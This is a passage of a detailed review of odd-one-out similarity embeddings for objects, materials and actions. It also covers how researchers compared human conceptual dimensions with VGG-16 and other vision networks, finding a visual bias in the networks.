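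| Listed properties, median AUC | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.718 | 0.569 |

The best word vectors match SPoSE on categories and listed properties, and are ahead by 0.01 on typicality. That lead is far smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.14 for a correlation of 0.55 across 25 objects. Odd-one-out choices therefore seem to contain about as much information about categories, properties and typicality as very large collections of text. SPoSE also represents this information with fewer dimensions, and does better on all three tests than word vectors with only 50 dimensions.

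These results are good evidence that the dimensions capture knowledge people use outside the odd-one-out task. They are weaker evidence that people represent objects with these particular dimensions. The 300-number sense vectors have quite different columns and were far worse than SPoSE at predicting odd-one-out choices, yet they did about as well as SPoSE on the three tests. Any representation that places birds near birds and tools near tools would probably do well on these tests.

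SPoSE was significantly better than the sense vectors for a few listed properties, including "is pink", "is small", "is flat" and "is white". Zheng and colleagues suggest that such properties strongly affect what people do with pictures but are less prominent in text.

They also tried the reverse, predicting each of the 49 dimensions from all 5,929 listed properties. The most influential properties made sense, such as "is red" for a dimension whose top objects are red. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, which they describe as good, though it corresponds to only about a third of the variation in the weights. Some of the rest is probably because the lists don't record the degree to which an object has each property.

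Changing the question is another way to test how much the results depend on the task. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026), online participants compared 190 object concepts by appearance, by use and function, and by the contexts in which the objects occur, in separate groups of trials. The usual task leaves people free to mix these considerations, so the SPoSE weights reflect the mixture they choose by default. People might weigh the same properties very differently when choosing a gift or packing a suitcase.

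### Materials

In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) applied SPoSE to materials. They chose 200 materials, including algae, brass, fleece, oil and rubber, from a list of concrete nouns and found three close-up photographs of each. About 5,000 online workers made 1.87 million choices about these 600 photographs.

In their task, participants saw a reference photograph above two others and picked which of the two was more like it. They judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. The task involves only two pairs, so guessing is right half the time.

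The fit started with 90 dimensions and kept 36. A separate group of participants gave them names such as "mineral", "metallic", "grainy", "viscous", "round" and "green". The three most common names for a dimension made up 81% of the answers on average, but only 15% for at least one dimension. Schmidt and colleagues warn against treating the most common name as a full summary of a dimension.

The model predicted 71.9% of choices on new trials, against a ceiling of 73.8%. For 60 photographs, the researchers also collected choices for every possible triplet, and the predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. The weights also held information about which material a photograph showed, as they had about object categories, although participants were not directly asked about either. A classifier that had seen two photographs of each material named the third correctly 47% of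 the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 materials.

Muttenthaler and colleagues had warned that a reference picture may lead people to compare everything on that picture's most prominent feature. Five to nine dimensions per photograph were enough to preserve 95–99% of the model's performance for materials, compared with six to eleven for objects. The lower range for materials is consistent with the warning, but photographs of materials may instead vary in fewer ways than photographs of objects.

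### Reachable scenes and actions

People usually deal with arrangements of things rather than single objects or surfaces. Josephs, Hebart and Konkle (2023), in *Dimensions underlying human understanding of the reachable world*, extended the odd-one-out method to pictures of "reachspaces" such as work desks, restaurant place settings and lab benches. *The world within reach*, which introduced a database of such pictures, defines reachspaces as near-scale environments that support actions with the hands. The pictures show each reachspace from the viewpoint of a person who would act in it. Bockes and colleagues cite the 2023 study as further evidence that a fairly small number of dimensions can capture similarity judgments.

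Their own 28 dimensions for one-second videos of actions include "craft", "sport", "speaking", "food" and "crowd". Eating has high weights on "mouth" and "food", while kissing has high weights on "mouth" and "interaction". They asked 21 participants to place 20 of the videos on a scale for each dimension, to check that people could recognise the dimensions. The scales had no names, only example videos marking points along them. The similarities computed from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those computed from the weights.

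Bockes and colleagues designed this test to find out whether people use the dimensions when they judge similarity. It shows that people can apply the dimensions after seeing examples of them, which is a weaker claim. A person could learn to sort videos by "force" from a few examples without having considered force in the original task.

In an earlier study, *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023) applied a sparse, non-negative factorisation to similarity judgments of actions in two separate sets of videos. Dimensions for eating, nature, reading, cleaning and work appeared in both sets. "Driving" was the only dimension from the first set without a counterpart in the second, possibly because the second set had few videos of driving.

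### Which dimensions recur

The table compares some of the 66 object dimensions with the dimensions for materials and actions.

| Objects | Materials | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Left out of the set | Food |
| Transportation or movement | Not pictured | Vehicle |
| Sports or playing | Not pictured | Sport |
| Child or cute | Not pictured | Child |
| Feminine (stereotypical) | Not pictured | Female |
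| Metallic or artificial | Metallic | None |
| Wood or brown | Wood | None |
| Red; green; white | Red; green; white | None |
| Circular or round | Round | None |

The dimensions of colour, shape and surface found for objects also appear for materials, while those of kind and social meaning also appear for actions. Bockes and colleagues sort all 28 action dimensions into human actions, living things, non-living things, environment, substance and force, so none is for colour or shape. The videos were in colour, so participants could have grouped people by the colour of their clothes, but clothing colour evidently predicted too few choices to produce a dimension.

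Colour seems to matter when it helps to identify what is in the picture. Schmidt and colleagues note that people often tell liquids apart by colour alone, as with water and wine, but recognise most objects by shape. Some dimensions are specific to one kind of picture. "Viscous" and "brittle" describe materials, while "speaking" and "gestures" describe what people do.

All of these matches are based on the dimensions' names. Dima and colleagues used word vectors to measure how close the names in their two sets were, and the table simply compares labels. Two dimensions called "food" could still rank the same pictures differently. Schmidt and colleagues propose testing objects and materials together, which would let researchers compare the weights themselves.

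### The choice of pictures

The missing "driving" dimension illustrates a general objection to the method, that the dimensions simply reflect what the researchers put into the set. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues removed a random 18% of the materials and refitted the model 50 times. A triplet can be used only if all three of its materials remain, so this removed about 45% of the choices. The correlation between the original dimensions and their closest matches in the refitted models fell by only 0.07 on average.

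They then removed 36 metals and stones, which are common in the set because English has many names for minerals. The results were much the same, although dimensions such as "metallic" and "golden, shiny" were affected slightly more. The "mineral" dimension became less prominent but did not disappear.

This is good evidence that the dimensions don't depend on the exact proportions of the set. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a whole category is missing, because removing 36 of the 56 metals and stones still left 20. Schmidt and colleagues expect that adding food, which they left out because it was hard to define as a material, would have produced further dimensions.

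They also argue that choosing materials by name had little influence, because similarities between the words explained only 11% of the variation in similarities between the photographs. But the names still determine which photographs people compare. A set with dozens of minerals contains many hard, shiny surfaces even if no participant thinks of the word "mineral".

THINGS has the same problem because every concept counts equally. An aardvark appears in about as many triplets as a cup, although most people handle cups every day and may never see an aardvark. The weights describe similarity across a catalogue of nameable objects, and a set that reflected everyday experience might give animals a smaller role. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that future sets account for how often people encounter each material and how much it matters to them.

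### One photograph for each concept

The object embedding uses a single photograph of each concept, so a photograph of a red car could give cars in general a high weight on "red". Each material has three photographs, which show how much this might matter. On a scale where two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.50, photographs of the same material averaged 0.84. The average was 0.97 for brick, straw and lava but only 0.60 for onyx, so one photograph would represent brick well and onyx poorly.

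Colour and texture were missing from the dimensions for nouns, and they are also the properties most likely to change between photographs. A weight on "animal" is therefore safer to apply to the whole concept than a weight on "red".

Researchers can estimate weights for new photographs without collecting new choices. Schmidt and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the 36 weights of a photograph from CLIP's response to it. For 48 new photographs, the predicted similarities correlated at 0.79 with people's judgments. The formula can give each photograph its own weights, but only on the dimensions found with the original set.

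### Who made the choices

The workers in the material and action studies all lived in the United States and took part online. Many answered carelessly. Bockes and colleagues discarded 38% of the workers' choices, mostly for being too fast or too repetitive, and report that the reachspace study discarded about 27%. Schmidt and colleagues discarded 3.3% of their main collection but 26% of the choices about the 48 new photographs, so data quality can vary greatly even within one study.

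Careless answers probably hide more dimensions than they create. Random clicks favour no pair of pictures, so they make every preference look weaker, and the dimensions that affect the fewest choices disappear first. For the action videos, agreement was 57% among online workers and 70% among 20 people in a laboratory. The two groups judged different triplets, so carelessness may explain only part of the gap.

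The rating test for actions provides some evidence that the dimensions are not specific to Americans. The dimensions came from American workers' choices, but 21 native German speakers recruited at the University of Regensburg could apply them when rating the videos. Both groups, however, belong to industrial Western societies.

Schmidt and colleagues expect that botanists, or people who live in rainforests, would need more dimensions to distinguish one kind of foliage from another. Such people would be a small minority in any online sample, so an embedding fitted to everyone's pooled choices would miss their finer distinctions. Finding those distinctions would require enough choices from each person or group to fit separate embeddings, and most workers contribute far too few for that.

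## Extracting a vision network's dimensions and matching them to human ones

A neural network can supply far more odd-one-out choices than any person, because a computer can calculate the choice for any triplet from the network's responses to the three images. Mahner and colleagues (2025) used this to compare people with neural networks. They fitted an embedding to a network's choices in the same way as to people's, then matched the dimensions of the two embeddings.

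### Turning activations into choices

The main network was VGG-16, which was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers often use it to model human vision, and earlier studies had found that it predicts human similarity judgments and brain activity fairly well. An image passes through a series of layers, each made up of units that output a number called an activation. The penultimate layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units, so each image produces 4,096 activations there.

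The researchers got a choice for three images by computing the dot product of each pair of lists and keeping the pair with the largest one. Suppose the layer had only three units, with activations of 3, 1 and 0 for a dog, 2, 2 and 0 for a cow, and 0, 1 and 4 for a car. The dot products are 8 for the dog and cow, 1 for the dog and car, and 2 for the cow and car, so the car is the odd one out.

They did this for 20 million random triplets from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. They fitted VICE to these choices from 32 seeds, starting with 150 dimensions each time, and ended with 70. The same method gave 68 dimensions for the 4.7 million human choices.

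VGG-16 assigns a category to a single image and does not perform the odd-one-out task itself. The researchers derived its choices by applying a rule to its activations. A different layer or similarity measure would give different choices from the same network, and possibly different dimensions.

### The layer, the similarity measure and the images

Mahner and colleagues chose the penultimate layer because it is closest to the network's output and its similarities best matched human ones. This choice favours agreement with humans, so the differences they found are more convincing than if they had picked a layer at random. However, results from one layer don't describe the whole network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters labelled 19% of dimensions from penultimate layers as semantic, compared with 3% of those from early layers.

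Earlier layers have a separate response for each position in the image, so the researchers averaged these responses before computing dot products. The average records how much of a feature an image contains but not where it is.

The dot product suits the penultimate layer of VGG-16 because the network sets negative activations there to zero, so no similarity can be negative. It also makes the comparison with people more direct, since VICE uses dot products too. But the dot product grows with the strength of the activations, just as it grows with the weights in an embedding. If two images have identical activations and the third has much stronger ones, the rule can pair one of them with the third instead of with each other. The cosine ignores overall strength, so it would keep the identical pair together.

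Many other networks have negative activations in their penultimate layers. For these, Mahner and colleagues used a different measure in their later work on SRF:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between two images' activations, and σ is 0.4 times the median distance between images. Two images at the median distance have a similarity of 0.04, and two at half that distance have 0.46, so only fairly close neighbours count as similar. SRF factorises the resulting similarity table directly, without simulating choices. It still fits each system separately, so researchers have to match the dimensions afterwards.

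Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more. VGG-16 may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for other networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but a poor one for networks trained on other data or for other purposes.

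Using 13 photographs per object gives a more precise picture of the network, but fewer choices involve each photograph. Each one appears in about 2,500 of the 20 million triplets, compared with about 7,600 for each object in the human data. Only about one in five of the 290 million possible pairs of photographs appears in any triplet. The embedding can estimate the similarity of the remaining pairs only if a few dozen dimensions account for most of the similarities.

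### Choices without noise

The simulated choices contain no noise, so each one is more informative than a human choice in one respect. But the network always makes the same choice for the same triplet, so its choices don't show how close the decision was. Dot products of 10.1, 10.0 and 2.0 lead to the same choice as 10.1, 3.0 and 2.0, although the first case is nearly a tie. If people were that undecided, about half of them would choose differently. The fit can partly recover how close a decision was from triplets of similar images, where a near tie will sometimes produce the other choice.

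Perfectly consistent choices also make the weights larger, because VICE predicts probabilities and can predict near-certain choices only with large weights. The prior limits this growth. A weight of 1.5 may therefore mean something different in the network's embedding than in the human one. Correlations between dimensions avoid this problem because they don't depend on scale.

Researchers could instead turn the dot products into probabilities and sample each choice from them, so that near ties split as they do among people. They would then have to decide how much randomness to add, which would affect how many dimensions remain after pruning.

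### How much the two embeddings capture

To evaluate an embedding, Mahner and colleagues used it to compute the probability of keeping each pair of objects together, averaged over all possible third objects. They then compared these probabilities with a table of similarities from the original data.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Compared with | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70 | Dot products of the network's activations | 84.03% |
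| People | 68 | Measured similarities of 48 objects | 82.85% |

The two percentages are similar but not directly comparable, because the human similarities contain noise and the network's activations do not. The 68 human dimensions explain 91.20% of the variance that any model could explain, which implies that noise accounts for about 9 percentage points of the total variance and that the embedding misses only about 8. For the network, the whole missing 16% is a shortfall of the embedding, although some of it may arise because choice probabilities and dot products are on different scales. By this measure, 68 dimensions describe people's similarities more completely than 70 describe the network's.

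The network's 70 dimensions include some related to food, technology, the home and fire, and others for things that are white, round, green, transparent or stringy. Several reflect basic shapes, such as boxes and tubes. Mahner and colleagues point out that the overt behaviour of networks like this one may not reveal that they have learned about shape. An analysis of the network's classifications alone could therefore miss the shape dimensions.

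### Predicting the weights of new images

The formula that Mahner and colleagues used to obtain weights for new images comes from ridge regression, which predicts the weight on each dimension from a sum over all 4,096 units:

predicted weight = constant + Σ (coefficient × activation)

Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients. Without this penalty, a formula with 4,096 coefficients could fit chance patterns in the particular images and fail on new ones. The formula was accurate enough to use in place of the embedding in most cases.

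However, the checks that use this formula test its predicted weights, not the weights in the embedding. A sum of thousands of terms is seldom exactly zero, while most weights in a sparse embedding are at or near zero. The formula is therefore likely to be least accurate for images that have little or none of the property.

### Three checks on what a dimension responds to

The heat maps, generated pictures and edited images all seemed to support the names of the network's dimensions. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a standard method for finding the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Researchers normally use it to see which parts of a photograph make a network classify it as a dog, for example, but Mahner and colleagues used it to see which parts affect the predicted weight on a dimension. For each position in the image, the method calculates how much the weight would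 change if the features there changed slightly, then averages over the features to produce a heat map. In a photograph of a red apple on a lawn, the map for a "green" dimension should highlight the grass.

The generated pictures came from StyleGAN-XL, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Starting from the pictures with the highest predicted weights on a dimension, the researchers adjusted the random numbers behind each one to minimise

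loss = −α × (weight on the dimension) − β × log(share of that dimension)

The constants α and β set the balance between the two parts. The first rewards a high weight on the chosen dimension, and the second rewards a picture whose weights are concentrated on that dimension. Without the second part, a crowded picture might score well by having high weights on many dimensions. Only the random numbers change during this process, while the generator, VGG-16 and the embedding stay fixed.

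Mahner and colleagues edited colour, object shape and background separately to distinguish the effects of properties that usually occur together. If most white objects in the set are also smooth, neither the top images nor the generated pictures can show which property matters. The edits are stronger evidence than those two checks because they show that changing a property changes the weight. But they cover only a few examples and do not rule out that other properties also raise the weight.

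### Matching dimensions across the two systems

All three checks concern only the network. To compare it with people, Mahner and colleagues correlated every human dimension with every network dimension across the objects and found the best match for each human dimension. They did the matching once with reuse, so that several human dimensions could share a network dimension, and once without. The invented correlations below show the difference.

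| Human dimension | Network dimension 1 | Network dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Fluffy or soft | 0.60 | 0.35 |

If network dimensions can be reused, both human dimensions match network dimension 1, and the average correlation is 0.68. Without reuse, "fluffy or soft" must be matched to network dimension 2, and the average falls to 0.55. Reuse can make the systems look too similar when one broad network dimension is matched to several human ones. Matching without reuse can make them look too different here, because with 68 human dimensions and 70 network ones, nearly every network dimension must be used, and the last few pairs are largely made up of whatever dimensions remain.

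The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually from there. Chance cannot explain the best matches, because with random weights the best of 70 candidates would correlate at only about 0.06 across 1,854 objects. But the tests of VICE used 0.80 as the threshold for counting a dimension as reproducible across seeds, so even the closest matches between people and the network would only just count as the same dimension if they came from two fits to the same data.

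RSA gives a correlation of 0.55 between the human and network similarities, or about 30% of the variance. A few very good matches between dimensions could produce this value, or many moderate ones. To find out which, the researchers ranked the network's dimensions by how well each matched a human one. They computed the network's similarities from the best dimension alone, then from the best two, and so on, and compared each version with the human similarities. They needed 40 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance explained, which must mean 95% of the roughly 30% that the whole network embedding explains.

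The agreement therefore comes from more than a handful of dimensions, but the exact number depends on how they are ranked. A dimension for orange things might match its human counterpart very well and still add little to the agreement, because it affects few pairs of objects. If the dimensions had been ranked by their contribution to overall similarity, fewer than 40 might have been enough to reach 95%.

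### The animal and string dimensions

Because a correlation does not show where two dimensions differ, Mahner and colleagues took highly correlated pairs and looked for images with high weights on both dimensions, only on the human one, or only on the network's.

Using this method, the researchers found that the network's animal-related dimension leaves out some animals and includes cages and mesh. An example with invented weights shows how this would affect choices.

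| Object | Human "animal" weight | Network "animal" weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jellyfish | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Cage | 0 | 1.2 |

The tiger has the same weight on this dimension in both embeddings, but the predicted choices differ. Based on this dimension alone, the human embedding predicts that 80% of choices will leave out the cage, while the network's embedding predicts that 73% will leave out the jellyfish and keep the tiger with the cage.

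Comparing dimensions one to one may cause part of the mismatch. Suppose 200 of the 1,854 objects are animals and people have a single dimension for all of them, while the network has one dimension for 120 of them and another for the other 80. Together, the network's two dimensions separate animals from everything else perfectly, but they correlate with the human dimension at only 0.76 and 0.61. The animals missing from the network's "animal" dimension might then have high weights on another one. This would fit Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that neural networks represent animals well, unlike royal or sports-related objects.

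A split like this can't explain the cages and mesh. Their high weights mean that the dimension responds to something other than whether an object is an animal. It might be a texture that fur and mesh share, or the network may have learned to associate cages with the animals that people photograph inside them. The study does not settle which, but editing photographs could help, for example by removing the bars from a picture of a caged animal or adding bars to a picture of a chair.

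The mismatch between the string-related dimensions may be milder. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the network's dimension might reflect thin, curvy shapes. If so, the name "string" is too narrow rather than wrong, since most string is thin and curvy.

### Why the image checks missed the mismatches

In a press release about the study, *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2025), Hebart recalls that the network's dimensions at first looked very similar to human ones. Mahner adds that standard techniques would have missed the problem with the animal dimension.

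The heat maps and generated pictures mostly show what produces a high weight, so they can miss that a dimension also responds to something its name leaves out. Edits can miss this too. Replacing the animal in a photograph with a plain object would lower the weight of an "animal" dimension whether it responded to animals alone or to both animals and mesh. A researcher would have to test a picture of mesh to tell the difference, and the name "animal" gives no reason to try one.

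The human embedding supplied those test cases because it has a weight for every object, including ones that no one would think to check. It also provides graded values for dozens of properties. No list of string-like or fluffy things exists, and a list would not show how string-like each object is. For animals, a list might have been enough, because animals are one of the 27 broad categories in THINGS and researchers could have looked for animals with low weights and other objects with high ones.

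The human dimensions are an imperfect standard because they come from noisy choices and may themselves blend several properties. The human weights also describe only one photograph of each object, so a disagreement over a single object could reflect an unusual photograph. Disagreements that recur across many objects of the same kind, such as cages and mesh, are better evidence that the network's dimension represents a different property.

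## Judging whether a network relies on visual or semantic dimensions

The cages in VGG-16's "animal" dimension are a flaw in that dimension alone. To compare the two embeddings as a whole, Mahner and colleagues also sorted every dimension by whether its images share a meaning or only an appearance. Most human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. The researchers call this difference a visual bias.

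### How the raters sorted the dimensions

Two experts from the researchers' laboratory looked at the images with the highest weights on each dimension and rated the dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of both, or unclear. They did not know whether it came from people or from a network. They agreed 81.86% of the time, and a third member of the laboratory settled the disagreements, which at that rate would be about 25 of the 138 human and VGG-16 dimensions.

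Some of the agreement could be due to chance. If each rater had randomly labeled 60% of the dimensions semantic, 20% visual, 12% mixed and 8% unclear, they would still have agreed 42% of the time. The actual rate is far higher, but some ratings could still be wrong for dimensions near the boundary between two labels.

Raters found five of the human dimensions (7.35%) and six of VGG-16's (8.57%) unclear. Mahner and colleagues give exact shares only for this rating and show the others in a bar chart. Semantic dimensions clearly dominate in humans, with only a few mixed ones, while VGG-16 has more visual and mixed dimensions. Because the unclear shares are similar, this difference can't come from raters marking more of the network's dimensions as unclear.

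The raters found the network's dimensions less interpretable when they judged whether each one reflected a single concept. This might have affected the visual ratings. If a dimension's top images show tigers and cages, which belong to different categories, a rater may call the dimension visual because of the stripes and bars. Some dimensions could therefore have been rated visual because they mix several concepts, not because the network responds to a particular appearance.

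### Other networks and earlier layers

To check that VGG-16 was not unusual, the researchers fitted embeddings to four more networks and gave the resulting dimensions to the same raters. All four had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did.

The most informative network is CLIP, because it learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories. Captions carry more meaning than category names, so we might expect CLIP's dimensions to be more semantic than VGG-16's. They were, but CLIP still had a visual bias. Mahner and colleagues conclude that classification training alone doesn't explain the bias. They suggest that training on images and text together, or on larger and more varied data, might reduce it. CLIP differs from VGG-16 in both respects, so comparing the two networks can't separate these effects.

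The researchers also fitted embeddings to three earlier layers of VGG-16, near the beginning, middle and end of the part that processes the image position by position, and all three had a stronger visual bias than the penultimate layer. Averaging over positions may have contributed, because it keeps colours and textures but loses the arrangement of parts that distinguishes a chair from a pile of wood. But the penultimate layer seems the fairest one to compare with people, and it still has the bias.

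A network with a visual bias can still contain semantic information. Burger (2025) predicted human dimensions from the responses of successive network layers, and the predictions improved steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Such a prediction can give a large weight to a signal that has little effect on the network's own similarities. The late layers may therefore contain much of the information people use to judge similarity, but that information may have less influence on which images the network treats as alike.

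### Removing one dimension at a time

The ratings count the "orange" and "food" dimensions equally, although "food" affects far more choices. Equal counting also matters for the human results. Of the 66 labels for the 2023 human embedding, 35 mainly concern kinds, functions, settings or social meaning, and 31 concern material, colour, shape or pattern, so a simple count of labels would give the semantic dimensions only a narrow majority. However, the raters judged photographs instead of labels, and their ratings were for a slightly different embedding.

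To find out which dimensions matter for choices, Mahner and colleagues used a jackknife procedure, named after a statistical method that leaves out one item at a time. It has four steps:

1. Use the whole embedding to predict the probability of each choice for a triplet.
2. Remove one dimension and recompute the probabilities.
3. Record the change as that dimension's relevance to the choice.
4. Put the dimension back and repeat the process with the next one.

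In the SPoSE example of the lobster, dog and tomato, the lobster and tomato are the most similar pair across all the embedding's dimensions combined, but only by a small margin.

| Dimension removed | Lobster–tomato | Lobster–dog | Dog–tomato | Predicted odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Dog |
| Red | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 | Tomato |
| Food | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.11 | Tomato |
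| Animal | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Dog |

Removing "red" lowers the probability of pairing the lobster with the tomato from 0.48 to 0.27 and reverses the choice. Removing "food" has almost the same effect. Removing "animal" makes the original choice more likely, because that dimension favored the competing pair.

The researchers ran this test on 10 million random triplets, found the most relevant dimension for each one, and tallied how the raters had classified it. The most relevant dimension was usually semantic for people, while visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant for VGG-16. People's preference for semantic dimensions was even stronger in this tally than in the ratings, although visual dimensions also affected some of their choices.

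Counting only the most relevant dimension may exaggerate the difference. In the example, if we count only removals that make the original choice less likely, "food" is about 0.01 more relevant than "red". The triplet would then count as semantic, although colour mattered almost as much. If semantic dimensions led this narrowly in most triplets, the tally would show a large lead. Adding up the relevance of all the dimensions would avoid the problem.

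Removing dimensions one at a time can also understate the importance of dimensions that support the same choice. Suppose two animals have a similarity of 6, half from "animal" and half from "fluffy", and neither has anything in common with the third object. Removing either dimension lowers the probability of keeping the animals together only from 0.995 to 0.91, while removing both lowers it to one third. In easy triplets like this, every dimension may seem to matter little, and small differences can decide which one counts as most relevant.

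The test also changes only the embedding, not the person or the network. Someone shown grey photographs might pay more attention to shape, and deleting "red" from a table of weights wouldn't reveal that shift. Researchers could test for it directly by collecting new choices about grey photographs and running the network on the same photographs.

### The same choice from different dimensions

People and the network often made the same choice based on similar dimensions. But Mahner and colleagues also found that a sizeable fraction of choices agreed even though the underlying representations differed strongly. The table below gives invented network weights for the same three objects.

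| Object | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Dog | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

With these weights, the network also pairs the lobster with the tomato, with a probability of 0.78. Removing "food" barely changes the probability (0.77), while removing "red" lowers it to 0.31. The human embedding gives the same pairing, but food and colour contribute to it about equally.

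The difference appears if we replace the tomato with a postbox that is just as red but isn't food. The human embedding then pairs the lobster with the dog, with a probability of 0.64, while the network's embedding pairs it with the postbox, with a probability of 0.77. A high rate of agreement on random triplets can therefore hide a difference that appears only when what an object is and how it looks favor different choices.

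To find cases where people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, the researchers ranked triplets by how much the relevance of the dimensions differed between people and the network. Their examples are therefore extreme, and the researchers do not report what percentage of matching choices came from different dimensions. Some differences may also be smaller than they appear, because the most relevant dimensions will differ whenever the network splits a human dimension in two.

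### Whether the ratings could create the difference

The raters were a small group, two people and a tie-breaker from one laboratory, and may have shared a view of what counts as semantic. They may also sometimes have guessed whether a dimension came from humans or the network. The human data had only one photograph of each object, while the network's data had 13. If the network's top images came from the full set, several photographs of the same kind of dog in one grid would have shown that the dimension came from the network.

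Mahner and colleagues repeated the comparison with a text embedding, which represents the meaning of words as lists of numbers, and again found a visual bias in the networks. They take this as evidence that the result was not solely a product of the raters' judgment. The check removes the raters' expectations, but a text embedding is an imperfect measure of meaning because it also contains some visual information. People write, for example, that lemons are yellow and balls are round.

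The study of object nouns supports the human half of the comparison without relying on these raters. When people saw only words, most of the pattern in their similarity judgments remained. They could still have imagined the objects, so this does not measure a purely semantic contribution.

The raters also relied on the top images, which can make a dimension look more coherent than it is. This probably leads the ratings to understate the network's visual bias. If other dimensions rated as semantic have the same kind of faults as "animal", the network's share of truly semantic dimensions is lower than the ratings suggest. The human dimensions could also have faults, and correcting for those could offset part of the difference this makes to the comparison with the network.

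The ratings are least reliable when a colour and a kind of object occur together, as with "green" and "plant". One rater might call such a dimension semantic and another might call it mixed. The network has more mixed dimensions than people do, so its apparent visual bias depends partly on whether we group "mixed" with "visual". A dimension for green, organic things is partly semantic, and counting it as half semantic would reduce the difference between the network and people.

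The image edits by Mahner and colleagues help to separate colour from kind of object in the network, but the researchers did not run a matching experiment with people. To learn which property matters more to each, we would need to show people and the network the same edited photographs, such as a purple lettuce and a green shoe.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The two embeddings also came from different data. People judged one photograph of each object, so their choices can't show whether they were responding to a car or to its colour. The network's embedding used 13 photographs of each object, which may show cars in many colours and against many backgrounds. This gives the fit more visual variation to explain, which could produce extra visual dimensions even if the network and people judged any one photograph in the same way.

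Direct comparisons between two photographs of the same object are too rare to be the main cause. About 0.15% of random triplets from the 24,102 images contain such a pair, or roughly 30,000 of the 20 million. The indirect effect is harder to rule out, since each photograph's own colours and background also affect comparisons with other objects. Fitting the network to the same 1,854 photographs that people saw would show how much the extra images contribute.

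Noise in people's choices may also have hidden some minor visual dimensions. This probably has little effect on the broad result, because the human embedding already captures most of the explainable variance. Any missing dimensions could increase the number of visual dimensions without explaining much of how people judge similarity.

A more serious objection is that the question let people draw on anything they knew about the objects. If they were asked to consider only appearance, their dimensions might be much closer to the network's.

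Other studies address quite different questions. Shoham (2024) had people rate the visual similarity of familiar faces and objects, either while viewing the images or while recalling them from their names. Shoham used VGG-16 to measure the visual content of these ratings, CLIP to measure content that is both visual and semantic, and a third kind of network to measure purely semantic content. Because VGG-16 was used to measure only the visual part of human similarity, nobody would expect it to account for the rest.

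Mahner and colleagues analysed the role of instructions in people's odd-one-out choices, but they call for more work on how instructions affect the comparison between people and networks. Until then, "people rely on semantic dimensions" is best read as describing what people do by default in this task. They may still be able to judge by appearance.

One might also object that VGG-16 learned to classify photographs, not to judge similarity, and that fur or stripes may be enough to tell its categories apart. Mahner and colleagues reply that classifying images and matching them with captions are themselves semantic tasks. Yet even the highest layers of networks trained on these tasks stayed strongly visual.

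This reply explains the networks convincingly, but it doesn't establish that people and networks recognise objects differently. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may rely mainly on visual information to recognise objects quickly, and draw on their other knowledge when they have time to compare objects. In that case, VGG-16 might model recognition reasonably well but similarity judgments poorly.

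### How widely the finding applies

Researchers can use brain recordings to study human vision without asking people to judge similarity. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) analysed scans of three people who viewed photographs from hundreds of THINGS categories. They measured how selectively the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and the upper layers of neural networks responded to each category. They then used the human object dimensions to predict the selectivity for each category.

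A small set of mostly semantic dimensions explained selectivity in the brain, while the networks required a larger set of mostly visual ones. This fits the visual bias and makes it less likely that the bias comes only from the instructions or from having time to reason. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a conference abstract with three participants. It also concerns which categories get a distinctive response rather than which images count as similar. The analysis used human dimensions for both systems, so it could not detect a property that only the networks represent.

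An older debate about whether networks rely on texture or shape shows why the choice of test matters. In 2019, researchers gave image networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and the networks tended to classify them by texture. Many people concluded that such networks rely mainly on texture. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a 2025 paper that disputes this conclusion, based on experiments that suppressed different features in a controlled way. A network might use texture when the two cues conflict but still depend on shape for ordinary images. Similarly, a network whose similarities are mostly visual could depend on semantic information for some other task.

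The results support the claim that when people freely judge the similarity of THINGS photographs, semantic dimensions matter more to their choices than to choices computed from VGG-16. The four other networks show the same pattern in the ratings, most weakly in CLIP, and the later comparison of 162 vision networks suggests that it is common. The size of the difference is less certain because it depends on how we treat mixed dimensions and whether we count dimensions or measure their effects. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences attributes the bias to "AI models" in general, but the 2025 study tested only networks that process images.

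Some newer image networks seem to have a related weakness. According to *When AI “thinks” like us* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2025), vision foundation models, large networks meant to serve many visual tasks, still have difficulty relating objects that are similar in meaning but look different. The institute worked with Google DeepMind and others on AligNet, a method that builds the structure of human semantic judgments into such models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that reducing the mismatch with people made the models more robust and better at generalising. If that holds up, training can change at least part of the difference.

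## Comparing many vision networks dimension by dimension

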